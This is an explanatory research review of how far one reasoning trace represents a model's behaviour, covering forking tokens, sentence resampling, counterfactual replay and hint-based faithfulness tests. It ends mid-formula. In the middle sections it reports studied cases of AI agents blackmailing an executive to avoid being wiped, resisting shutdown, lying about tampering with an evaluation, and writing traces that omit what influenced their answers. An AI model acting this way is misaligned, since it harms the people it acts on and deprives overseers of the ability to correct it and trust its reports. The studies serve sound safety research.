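In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one trace may contain the solution 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and another 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. These traces differ in method but have the same outcome, because both solve the puzzle. Two traces with the same solution may still differ in wording, and a trace that stops without a solution has a different outcome.

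Traces can vary a lot in one of these respects and very little in another. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that correct traces for an ordinary problem can reach the same answer in very different ways. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) builds a benchmark from problems that several valid procedures can solve. Researchers need a trace with a typical outcome to predict what a model will do, and one whose method is also typical to explain how the model usually gets there.

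### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the answer. They started from one text by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, such as its greedy response to a question. At each position they considered up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, put each in place, and generated 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. The chance of answer a at position t is then

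P(a | text before t) = Σ P(w | text before t) × P(a | text before t, w),

where the sum runs over the possible tokens w. A *forking token* is one whose replacement by another likely token leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, the researchers measured how far the answer distribution at each position had moved from the distribution at the start, and ran a statistical test for sudden breaks in that series.

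One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34, the greedy text named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and almost all continuations from that point gave her name. The greedy trace therefore ended with a different answer from the one that was most common at the start. A reader who saw only its last line would have thought the model nearly certain, although its certainty at the first token was about 40%.

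The test found at least one such break in 63% of texts on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% on mathematics and general knowledge, 7% on story writing, and none on a simple puzzle about coin flips. Where it found none, the model had usually given one outcome a high probability throughout.

A text without a sudden break can still be unrepresentative. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that sampling would produce a whole text without choosing a token that sharply shifted the answer distribution. For a question with two answers, a sharp shift is roughly a move from 50–50 to 92–8. The average chance was between 13% and 33% depending on the task, and 20% on the coin puzzle. A greedy text can have no sudden break even though most sampled texts would include a sharp shift, because it can pass many unlikely forks, each of which changes the odds only slightly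 when the model doesn't take it.

The estimates may exaggerate the instability. Sampling already favours likely continuations, but the paper's formula also weights each one by its probability. If the researchers applied the formula as written, a few of the 30 continuations could have dominated each estimate. They also tested only about 30 questions per task, because analysing one text took about a million tokens.

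A LessWrong post, *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces*, found similar jumps in a newer Qwen reasoning model. On one anatomy question, about 30% of continuations were correct before the trace stated where something lay relative to a muscle, and about 80% were correct afterwards. The model had given the first word of that statement a probability of 14%, so greedy decoding would have chosen a different word if any was more likely. The author chose three striking examples by hand and used 20 continuations per token, so the post shows that such jumps happen but not how often.

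The tokens at a fork can look trivial. In one arithmetic problem that Bigelow and colleagues studied, the leading answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which branches traces at selected points, also found that its most prominent forking tokens were symbols such as brackets, variables and equals signs. On a set of competition problems, 83% of its branching points came during or just after a key reasoning step. To find which steps matter most, researchers need further experiments in which they replace whole sentences.

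### Continuing a trace from the middle

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, tested greedy traces more directly. They had each of seven open reasoning models generate one greedy trace per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. They cut each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", had the model continue from each cut, and compared the most common answer among the continuations with the original trace's answer.

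The most common answer was usually at least as accurate as the greedy trace's answer. Its largest advantage was 13 percentage points (four of 30 problems) on the 2024 competition and 10 points (three of 30) on the 2025 one. In some cases the model reached the right answer from most points in its reasoning, but the greedy trace went wrong near the end. The answers also varied less on problems the greedy trace got right.

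Part of the advantage may come from extra room to reason. Hammoud and colleagues limited each call to 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation from late in a trace could run well past the point where the original had to stop. In one version of the experiment, they also used greedy decoding for the continuations. These should have reproduced the rest of the original greedy trace exactly, but the answers often changed depending on where the trace was cut, so greedy decoding did not give one fixed result. Rounding effects, the token limit or small differences in how the software presented the partial trace could all be responsible.

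*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* follows the chances of every answer through a trace. At the start and after every 16 tokens, it generates 16 continuations and estimates the probability of answer a as

(number of continuations that end in a) / 16.

The series of estimates is the *answer-distribution trajectory*. The researchers used it to separate failures that look identical from the final answer. In an "escape", the correct answer is the most likely one at the start but not at the end. In a "stochastic miss", the correct answer is still the most likely at the end, but the sampled trace happens to give a wrong answer that the model would usually not have given from that point. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns.

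The study covered 16 open models and four sets of school-level mathematics and science questions. The researchers computed seven measures of each trajectory, such as how many answers were in contention and how early one of them won. Depending on the measure, about half to nearly nine-tenths of the variance was among traces by the same model on the same set of questions. Because the researchers sampled only one main trace per question, this variance combines differences between traces with differences between questions, and it can't be used to determine how widely traces from one prompt differ.

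Sixteen continuations also give only a rough estimate. If two answers each have a true probability of 50% at every checkpoint, the recorded leader will change between consecutive checkpoints more than half the time by chance. The main traces were sampled at temperature 0.7, so the study doesn't directly compare them with greedy traces.

### A search agent that rarely reported under greedy decoding

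*Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy and sampled runs of an agent. The agent is a small model trained to explore a software project, work out which files a reported bug involves, and write a report for a larger model that would fix the bug. It ran on 450 tasks, once per task with greedy decoding and once per task at temperature 0.9.

| | Greedy | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
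| Share of tasks on which the agent wrote a report | 0.213 | 0.718 |
| Average share of the right files named in a report | 0.517 | 0.426 |
| Overall score | 0.1104 | 0.3058 |

The overall score is the product of the two rows above it, apart from rounding. Sampling made the individual reports somewhat worse, but the agent wrote more than three times as many. In the greedy runs, the agent seldom committed to an answer, which made it look as if it could seldom find the files. Technical timeouts ended 24 of the greedy runs, but on the other 426 tasks the sampled score was still 2.65 times the greedy score.

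The experiment measured an agent's ability to find files, not whether it misbehaved, and it involved one small model. It does show that greedy decoding can change how often an agent takes a decisive step. If that step were harmful, a test at temperature 0 could badly underestimate the risk. In another agent, the effect might be the opposite. Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary with the seed and temperature.

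### How training narrows the range

There is also good evidence that modern training makes traces more alike. Developers train reasoning models largely by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model attempts problems many times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the texts that led to correct ones. This leaves less probability for all other texts.

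Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved within k attempts if at least one of k sampled rollouts was correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts before training than after. In another run, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 attempts fell.

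Yue and colleagues also plotted how often one model solved each problem. After training, more problems had a success rate of zero or near 100%, and fewer had a low but positive rate. Outcomes on a given problem therefore varied less, which makes any single trace a better guide to the others. Raising the trained models' temperature until their output was as varied as before training did not restore the lost coverage.

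Training can also narrow the range of methods a model uses while its answers stay correct. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with Countdown puzzles because a program can list every valid solution. They trained a small model and sampled 320 rollouts per puzzle at several stages of training. Between steps 50 and 275, the single-attempt success rate rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in the rollouts fell from 34% to 11%. The share also halved on puzzles that the model could solve throughout.

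Most of the loss happened at the opening. The change in probability per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it. When the researchers supplied an opening that the trained model rarely chose, such as "4 ×", its rate of valid solutions with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still use those methods but had almost stopped choosing them. An evaluator who reads a few uniform traces could therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't use other methods.

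The narrowing appears even among correct traces. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the variety of correct rollouts from a Qwen model in three ways, on six sets of mathematics problems. After standard reinforcement learning, all three scores were lower on all six sets. A different training method raised two of the scores on school-level problems but lowered the third, so a single "diversity" score can mislead.

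Not all training has this effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's traces solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. In the Countdown study, a model trained on worked examples kept more than twice the coverage of the one trained by reinforcement learning.

Evidence about wording is harder to interpret. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1. They measured similarity with *embeddings*, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same question was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

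Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the high similarity in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* but objected to the comparison. Two responses to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. Pairs of different metaphors, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained under the stricter comparison.

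When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river, and the rest used dozens of rarer images. A single response would probably have mentioned a river and given no hint of the rarer images. Both studies examined finished responses, so they don't show how similar the underlying reasoning was.

The evidence for narrowing is compatible with the evidence for forks, because training can make most outcomes uniform and still leave some prompts where the result depends on a few tokens. Kortukov and colleagues found that their samples of ten responses agreed on some prompts and split on others.

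### When one trace is enough

One trace is enough to predict the outcome when nearly every rollout from that prompt ends the same way. The greedy trace alone can't show this, because its text may sound confident even when the outcome depended on an early choice between continuations. A researcher can check by sampling a few complete rollouts from the original prompt, using different random seeds and the same settings users will have. Sampling from the middle of the greedy trace isn't enough, because every continuation keeps the same opening.

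If sampled rollouts often disagree with the greedy trace, a small sample will usually show it. In the worked example with openings A, B and C, the greedy trace is harmless and 25.8% of sampled rollouts are harmful. A sample of five rollouts would include a harmful one 78% of the time, and a sample of ten would include one 95% of the time. The researcher can stop at the first disagreement, because it shows that the greedy outcome isn't the only likely one.

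A small sample is much worse at ruling out rare outcomes. If n independent rollouts all agree, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a different outcome is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Rollouts that all agree | Upper limit on the chance of another outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The number of rollouts needed depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. Ten matching rollouts may be enough to show how a model usually answers a mathematics question. A company whose agent could delete a customer's data would need more, because the chance of a deletion could still be as high as 26% after ten rollouts without one.

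Rollouts that reach the same answer may also use different methods. Ten Countdown rollouts may all reach 24 by several routes, and a reader who studies one of them will learn only one route. To claim that a trace shows how the model usually reasons, a researcher has to read the other rollouts and sort them by method. If they all use the same method, the limits in the table apply to the chance that another rollout would use a different one.

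## Which steps in a trace change the outcome

Reading many rollouts of one prompt may show how the model usually reaches its answer without showing which sentences affect that answer. Reasoning models check their work, repeat themselves and drop ideas, so much of a trace could be removed without changing the outcome. To find the sentences that matter, researchers replace a sentence, have the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times, and compare the outcomes.

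The studies of forking tokens did this one token at a time. Bogdan and Macar prefer to work with sentences, because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens and a sentence often makes a single point.

### Forcing an early answer

An older method that takes less compute is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* did this by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" after each sentence, collecting 100 answers at each point, and measuring how much the answers changed from one sentence to the next. Sentences that carried out calculations changed the answers most.

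Measuring a sentence's importance by forcing an answer partway through the trace gives the credit to whichever sentence finishes the work. If a model decides at sentence 13 to try a new approach and gets the result at sentence 40, an answer forced at sentence 14 can't benefit from the decision, so the decision looks unimportant.

In one trace, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. It first multiplied five digits by four, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three binary digits. At sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead. When the researchers let the model continue freely from each point, its accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer at each point did not show the rise at sentence 13. Bogdan and Macar add that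 people who judge importance by reading a trace also often miss such sentences.

### Replacing a sentence and sampling again

*Thought Anchors* therefore measures *counterfactual importance* by resampling. For a sentence S, the procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including S, generate 100 rollouts from there, and record the outcomes.
2. Go back to the point just before S and generate 100 more, so that the model writes some new sentence T in its place.
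3. Discard the rollouts in which T means much the same as S, and compare the remaining outcomes with those from the first step.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

importance(S) = D_KL[ P(outcome | T differs from S) ‖ P(outcome | S kept) ],

where D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over the possible outcomes a. It is zero when the two distributions match, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat.

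In the worked example with openings A, B and C, the chance of harm is 0.50 when the trace opens with B. Without B, the model opens with A or C, and the chance of harm is (0.008 + 0.075) / (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.128. So

importance(B) = 0.128 ln(0.128/0.50) + 0.872 ln(0.872/0.50) ≈ 0.31 nats.

Step 3 makes a large difference here. The model writes B again in 35% of the new rollouts. If the researcher kept those rollouts, the comparison would be between 0.258 and 0.50, and the importance would fall to about 0.12.

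By the same formula, C has an importance of only 0.008 nats, and A has the highest of the three, at 0.96 nats, because it nearly always prevents harm. The divergence is never negative, so readers also need the two underlying rates to know whether a sentence made harm more or less likely.

The researchers applied the method to ten competition-style mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, with an average of 144 sentences per trace, and left out sentences after the model had settled on an answer. Sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or backtracked had more counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or calculated, although calculations were the most common. This is nearly the reverse of the result from forced answers. It makes sense if a plan largely determines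 the calculations that follow it, since resampling from the middle of a calculation will usually produce the same calculation.

A variant of the method measures the effect of a sentence S on a later sentence. It takes the probability that the later sentence appears when S is kept and subtracts the probability that it appears when S is replaced. Unlike the divergence, this difference can be negative, which indicates that S makes the later sentence less likely.

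### When a removed idea comes back

After a sentence is deleted from a trace, the model may express the same content later. If a researcher deletes "I should check the units" at sentence 20, the model may write it at sentence 24, and the outcome will then be the same as before. The researcher could wrongly conclude that checking the units made no difference.

Macar and colleagues respond by removing the content each time it returns. They resample from the sentence's position and find the sentence in the new text most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they move to that sentence, resample from there, and add one to a count. They stop when no sentence passes the threshold or the count reaches a set limit. The final count is the original sentence's *resilience*.

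They then use the rollouts in which the content stayed away for good to calculate a stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ P(outcome | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ P(outcome | S kept) ].

Suppose that half the rollouts that open with A or C reach B's idea later, and that 22.5% of those end in harm, compared with 3% of the others. The average is still about 12.8%, so B's ordinary importance is still 0.31 nats. The stricter score compares 3% with 50%, so it is higher, at 0.56 nats.

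The stricter score is open to selection bias, because the rollouts in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a model that accepts its shutdown in the first few lines has little reason to mention survival afterwards. A low rate of blackmail in such rollouts wouldn't show that talk of survival causes blackmail.

### Did self-preservation cause the blackmail?

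Macar and colleagues used both measures on the blackmail scenario, which they adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. At 4:53 pm Alex reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, that only the new chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The researchers resampled from every sentence of the 80 blackmailing traces described above. A separate language model labelled each sentence by its function and sorted the final responses into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

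In all four models, self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience of any category and vanished after about 1 to 4 removals. Many traces contained such sentences, and a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would change the blackmail rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points if about half of the rollouts ended in blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email the officer and threaten to expose the affair, had the highest scores. The ordinary importance measure had shown little difference between the categories.

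The researchers also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, which barely changed the blackmail rate. They suggest that these sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

The finding about plans is less informative than it looks. The stricter score counts only rollouts in which nothing resembling the original sentence appears later. When that sentence is a plan to threaten the officer, this excludes most rollouts in which the model goes on to threaten him, so the score is bound to be high.

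The same selection makes the finding about self-preservation more convincing. If rollouts that never mention survival tend to be those in which the model gives in early, the stricter score should exaggerate the importance of sentences about survival. That score was still close to zero.

Another reason for caution is that all 80 traces in the study led to blackmail, so it didn't test sentences from traces in which the model held back. In the worked example, opening A is the most important, but only 3% of harmful rollouts start with it, so a study of harmful rollouts alone would almost never examine it. Similarly, a sentence that stops a model from blackmailing anyone could be very important but hardly ever appear in these traces.

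The measures also rely on embeddings to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. Macar and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity, so half of all sentence pairs count as different by definition. "I must survive" and "Kyle has to be stopped before five" could count as different even if the same concern lies behind both. Self-preservation would then seem to disappear even though only the wording had changed.

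The method can also miss causes when there are several. If either of two sentences is enough to produce blackmail, removing only one has no effect, so both appear unimportant. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges this problem. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found a real case when they varied a prompt instead of a trace. Their agent had to improve a funding email for a company that helped a government spy on an ethnic minority, and it often warned the investors. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warning rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several stronger triggers, the same change reduced it from 19% to 3%.

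Still, repeated removal can detect a motive in a trace. Singh and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 in a scenario where it finds a note from a "previous instance" of itself, which admits to tampering with an evaluation. When asked afterwards whether anything suspicious had happened, R1 often lied. The researchers then had R1 continue its traces, rejecting every sentence that discussed who had written the note, and the rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This shows that the method does not produce a near-zero result for every motive, although this study and the one on self-preservation used different models, scenarios and ways of judging similarity.

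The most serious difficulty is that a motive may influence the outcome without appearing in the trace. When the researchers delete "My primary goal is survival", the prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model reads both before it writes each new sentence. Macar and colleagues call the result a "null finding" and don't treat it as settling whether current models act to preserve themselves.

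To test a motive that a model doesn't write down, researchers have to change the situation. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked 15 models to make decisions about the models' own future, such as whether to accept a shutdown. The models blocked the outcome the user wanted in 24% of episodes when the threatened consequence was deletion, and in 12% when it was a restriction. *SurvAIval* defines self-preservation by what an agent does and makes no claim about intent, and a restriction may also interfere less with the agent's work. But what happens to the agent evidently affects its behaviour in some settings. A threat of deletion could also affect behaviour in the blackmail scenario, even if the sentences about survival have almost no effect.

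### Edits the model would not have written

In resampling, the model generates the replacement sentence, whereas many earlier experiments inserted text written by a person. In a second part of their study, Macar and colleagues examined whether this difference matters. An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise.

The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, asked a question, suggested an alternative or called for a pause. They did the same for whistleblowing, in which the model reports the officer's conduct to someone else to stop the wipe. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces and from other traces by the same model. For the on-policy versions, they had the model generate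 a batch of possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. They placed the sentences at the five most important positions in each trace.

Off-policy edits mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy edits had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. An agent also composed sentences while seeing the probability the model assigned to each word, but these were still less effective than the model's own.

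Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the text immediately around each edit, looking at 128 characters on either side.

| What the model did next | Handwritten sentence | From another model | From the same model, other trace | Resampled (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored it | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged it | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
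| Blackmail: shifted its plan | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored it | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged it | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: shifted its plan | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. But the two kinds of edits shifted its plan at surprisingly similar rates, 62% to 65% for off-policy edits and 67% for on-policy ones. Handwritten sentences often redirected the next few words but rarely changed the outcome, so the model must usually have returned to its original course later. Some of the shifts were also minor, such as one from how to exploit the officer's affair to how to exploit his passcode.

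In slides about the work, the researchers explain that unfamiliar text triggers the model's habit of correcting errors, so it treats the inserted sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". The second description fits other evidence better. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of a set of traces and asked four open models which ones had changed. Even when warned that traces might have been altered, the models generally did only slightly better than chance. They were no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces, which doesn't fit "not me" well. They located an irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases when told that there was one, but could hardly ever locate a paraphrased or missing step.

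A model may also react to foreign text that it can't identify, so *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a model reacts to such text and whether it can identify it. A model that fails Napa and colleagues' test could still be quick to abandon a handwritten doubt because the doubt doesn't fit the preceding text.

The experiment doesn't establish whether being on-policy is what matters. A sentence the model writes for a particular point in a trace can refer to the plan under discussion, unlike a stock line such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Objections written by a person for each trace might work nearly as well as resampling, but the experiment didn't test them.

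These results weaken an inference from older tests, in which researchers edited a trace and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't using its written reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones do. But an unchanged answer can also mean that the model identified the edit as an error and returned to its earlier reasoning. If larger models are better at this, they will seem to ignore their traces more. An edit that changes the answer is easier to interpret, because the model must have used the text in some way.

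However, not all the older tests fail for this reason. When Macar and colleagues repeated their experiment on mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had no local effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, and the handwritten sentences shifted the plan more often. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Hand edits may therefore test arithmetic reasonably well but decisions about blackmail poorly.

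### The price, and a cheaper method

If the blackmail traces averaged fifty sentences, the basic measurements would take 4 models × 20 traces × 50 sentences × 100 rollouts, or 400,000 rollouts. Repeated removal would add more rollouts. Covering every sentence in the mathematics study's 20 traces, at 144 sentences each, would take about 288,000 rollouts.

Even that many rollouts give imprecise scores. When a sentence has no effect and two outcomes are equally likely, comparing 100 rollouts with 100 others will still produce a divergence of about 0.01 nats on average by chance. The self-preservation scores are below this level, which suggests that outcomes around those sentences varied much less than a coin toss, or that the calculation smoothed them. The ranking of categories is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

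Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time from a finished trace and has the model calculate how probable the remaining sentences are without it. If deleting sentence 12 makes sentence 43 much less probable, the method counts sentence 12 as influencing sentence 43. The researchers fit a linear model to these changes to score every pair of sentences. A trace with 144 sentences needs about 144 passes through the model, plus a few for the prompt. The method generates no new text, and a pass over existing text takes far less compute than writing thousands of new tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's scores predicted the effects of deletions up to 15% to 30% better than an earlier single-trace method from *Thought Anchors*.

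AttriCoT explains why the model wrote these particular sentences, but it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Deleting a sentence might make the exact words of a threatening email much less probable while the model remains just as likely to send a threat in other words. AttriCoT also leaves a gap where the sentence was, so the model scores a text that it might never have written.

*Thought Anchors* offers some evidence of how well single-trace methods agree with resampling. Its single-trace method blocks the model's later computations from drawing on a chosen sentence and measures how much the probabilities of later tokens change. The results correlated with those of resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Because the single-trace method takes little compute, it might help researchers choose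 which sentences to resample, but it can't yet replace resampling.

### What this run would have said

An investigator with one harmful log may only want to know whether that rollout would still have ended in harm if one sentence had been different and the randomness had otherwise been the same.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) explains the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. Resampling is an *intervention*, which changes something and then draws new outcomes. The investigator is asking for a *counterfactual*, which changes one part of an event that has already happened and keeps the rest, including the results of the random draws.

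To answer this, one has to separate the luck from the model. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do so with a known method of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token v, the software draws a random number U_v from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks

the token with the largest value of ln P(v) + U_v.

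This selects each token v with probability exactly P(v), so the text is an ordinary sample. But all the randomness now comes from the numbers U_v, and the software can save them, or the state of the generator that produced them, and reuse them after someone changes the text.

Suppose the openings A, B and C are single tokens and the noise in one run was 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The table shows the scores for the original prompt and for two rewritten prompts that make B less likely, with probabilities in brackets.

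| Opening | Noise | Original prompt | Mild rewrite | Strong rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.82 (0.40) | −0.59 (0.50) | **−0.41** (0.60) |
| B | 0.9 | **−0.15** (0.35) | **−0.37** (0.28) | −0.71 (0.20) |
| C | 0.3 | −1.09 (0.25) | −1.21 (0.22) | −1.31 (0.20) |

This run opened with B. It would still have opened with B after the mild rewrite, but with A after the strong one. Resampling would show only that B had become less common.

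Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a short story about a Captain Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the old noise, it followed the original for several sentences before the plot changed, so that Maeve gets back her lost love instead of losing everything as Lyra does. Across 4,000 edited answers to ordinary questions, reusing the old noise also produced continuations closer to the originals than new noise did.

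Most logs record the text but not the sampling noise. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to infer noise that could have produced a given text. At each position, they draw a score for the token the model chose, draw lower scores for all the others, and subtract each token's log probability from its score to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactuals. In one test, they altered a model's stored knowledge to place the Louvre in Rome and asked how 75 sentences that placed it in Paris would have read. About 55% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed, including the museum's date and founder.

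Fixing the noise and resampling can give very different answers about the same incident. Suppose a rollout opened with B and ended in harm, and we want to know how likely harm would have been if it had opened with C. Resampling gives 30%. To calculate the answer with fixed noise, we treat the final action, for simplicity, as a single choice between harm and no harm. Half of all possible noise leads to harm after B, and 30% leads to harm after C. With the Gumbel method, any noise that leads to harm after C also leads to harm after B. Since this rollout's noise did lead to harm after B, the chance that it would also have led to harm after C is 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

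That 60% depends on the Gumbel method. Another sampler could draw a number between 0 and 1, choosing harm after B if the number is below 0.50 and harm after C if it is above 0.70. The chances of harm would still be 50% and 30%, but no number leads to harm in both cases, so the counterfactual probability would be 0%. Counting outcomes can't distinguish the two samplers. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that a counterfactual requires an assumption about how the sampler works. A company can avoid this assumption if it knows how its own sampler works and records the random draws, but an outsider with only a transcript has to make it.

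The Gumbel method also always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. This can mislead when the token's meaning depends on context. If an agent chose option 2 from a menu and an investigator reorders the menu, reusing the old noise will make "2" more likely again, although it now stands for a different action. Replacing a sentence with one of a different length causes a similar problem, because every later piece of noise then applies to a different word.

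*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the method to an agent and its environment to examine what the agent would have reported if the user had given a different instruction. This requires a model of how the environment would have responded to actions the agent never took.

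## Is faithfulness a property of one trace or of many?

Something in a prompt can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning trace. Researchers call a trace *faithful* to the degree that it states what influenced the answer. Reading a trace can't reveal the influences it omits, so the most common way to test faithfulness is to change the prompt and compare the answers.

### The hint test

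In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a suggestion such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". When the suggestion changes the model's answer to B, they count the trace as faithful if it mentions the suggestion's influence and unfaithful if it doesn't.

According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prompt could bias a model's answers without the model revealing the source of the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model needed its trace. They sampled 100 traces per problem and forced an early answer after each sentence. They call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. The trace changed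 the final answer less than 10% of the time on easy science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the hint test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hints. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Reasoning for No Reason*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it seemed to rely on it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The test first has to establish that the hint affected the answer, which is harder than it looks, but many people took such figures to mean that most traces are unfaithful.

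### What a changed answer shows

Suppose a model gives answer B in 20% of rollouts, and a hint towards B has no effect on the model. If a researcher samples one rollout without the hint and one with it, the answer will still change to B 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). The trace won't mention the hint's influence, because there was none, and the researcher will count it as unfaithful.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) may have mislabelled some traces as driven by a hint. It took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint towards the right answer, and labelled a trace as hint-driven if the model now gave that answer. This produced 185 traces from a Llama model and 70 from a Qwen model. Some of those answers may not have depended on the hint, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second attempt without help. *CRoS* (2026) reduces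 this risk by using open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly and adding hints towards wrong answers, which the model would rarely reach by guessing.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports that most hint tests use greedy decoding instead of sampling. This removes chance variation but gives only one answer per prompt. A hint could raise the probability of answer B from 5% to 45% without changing the greedy answer. It could also change the greedy answer by slightly shifting the probabilities of two nearly tied answers.

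The effect of a hint is a difference between two rates, so measuring it takes many rollouts with the hint and many without. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this for three small reasoning models. For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, and generated 200 or 500 rollouts per pair under each condition. The prompt attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or the user's dog.

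They found that a hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by a factor that, on average, hardly depends on how likely the answer was to begin with. If π(j) is the probability of answer j without the hint, then the probability with a hint towards i is approximately proportional to

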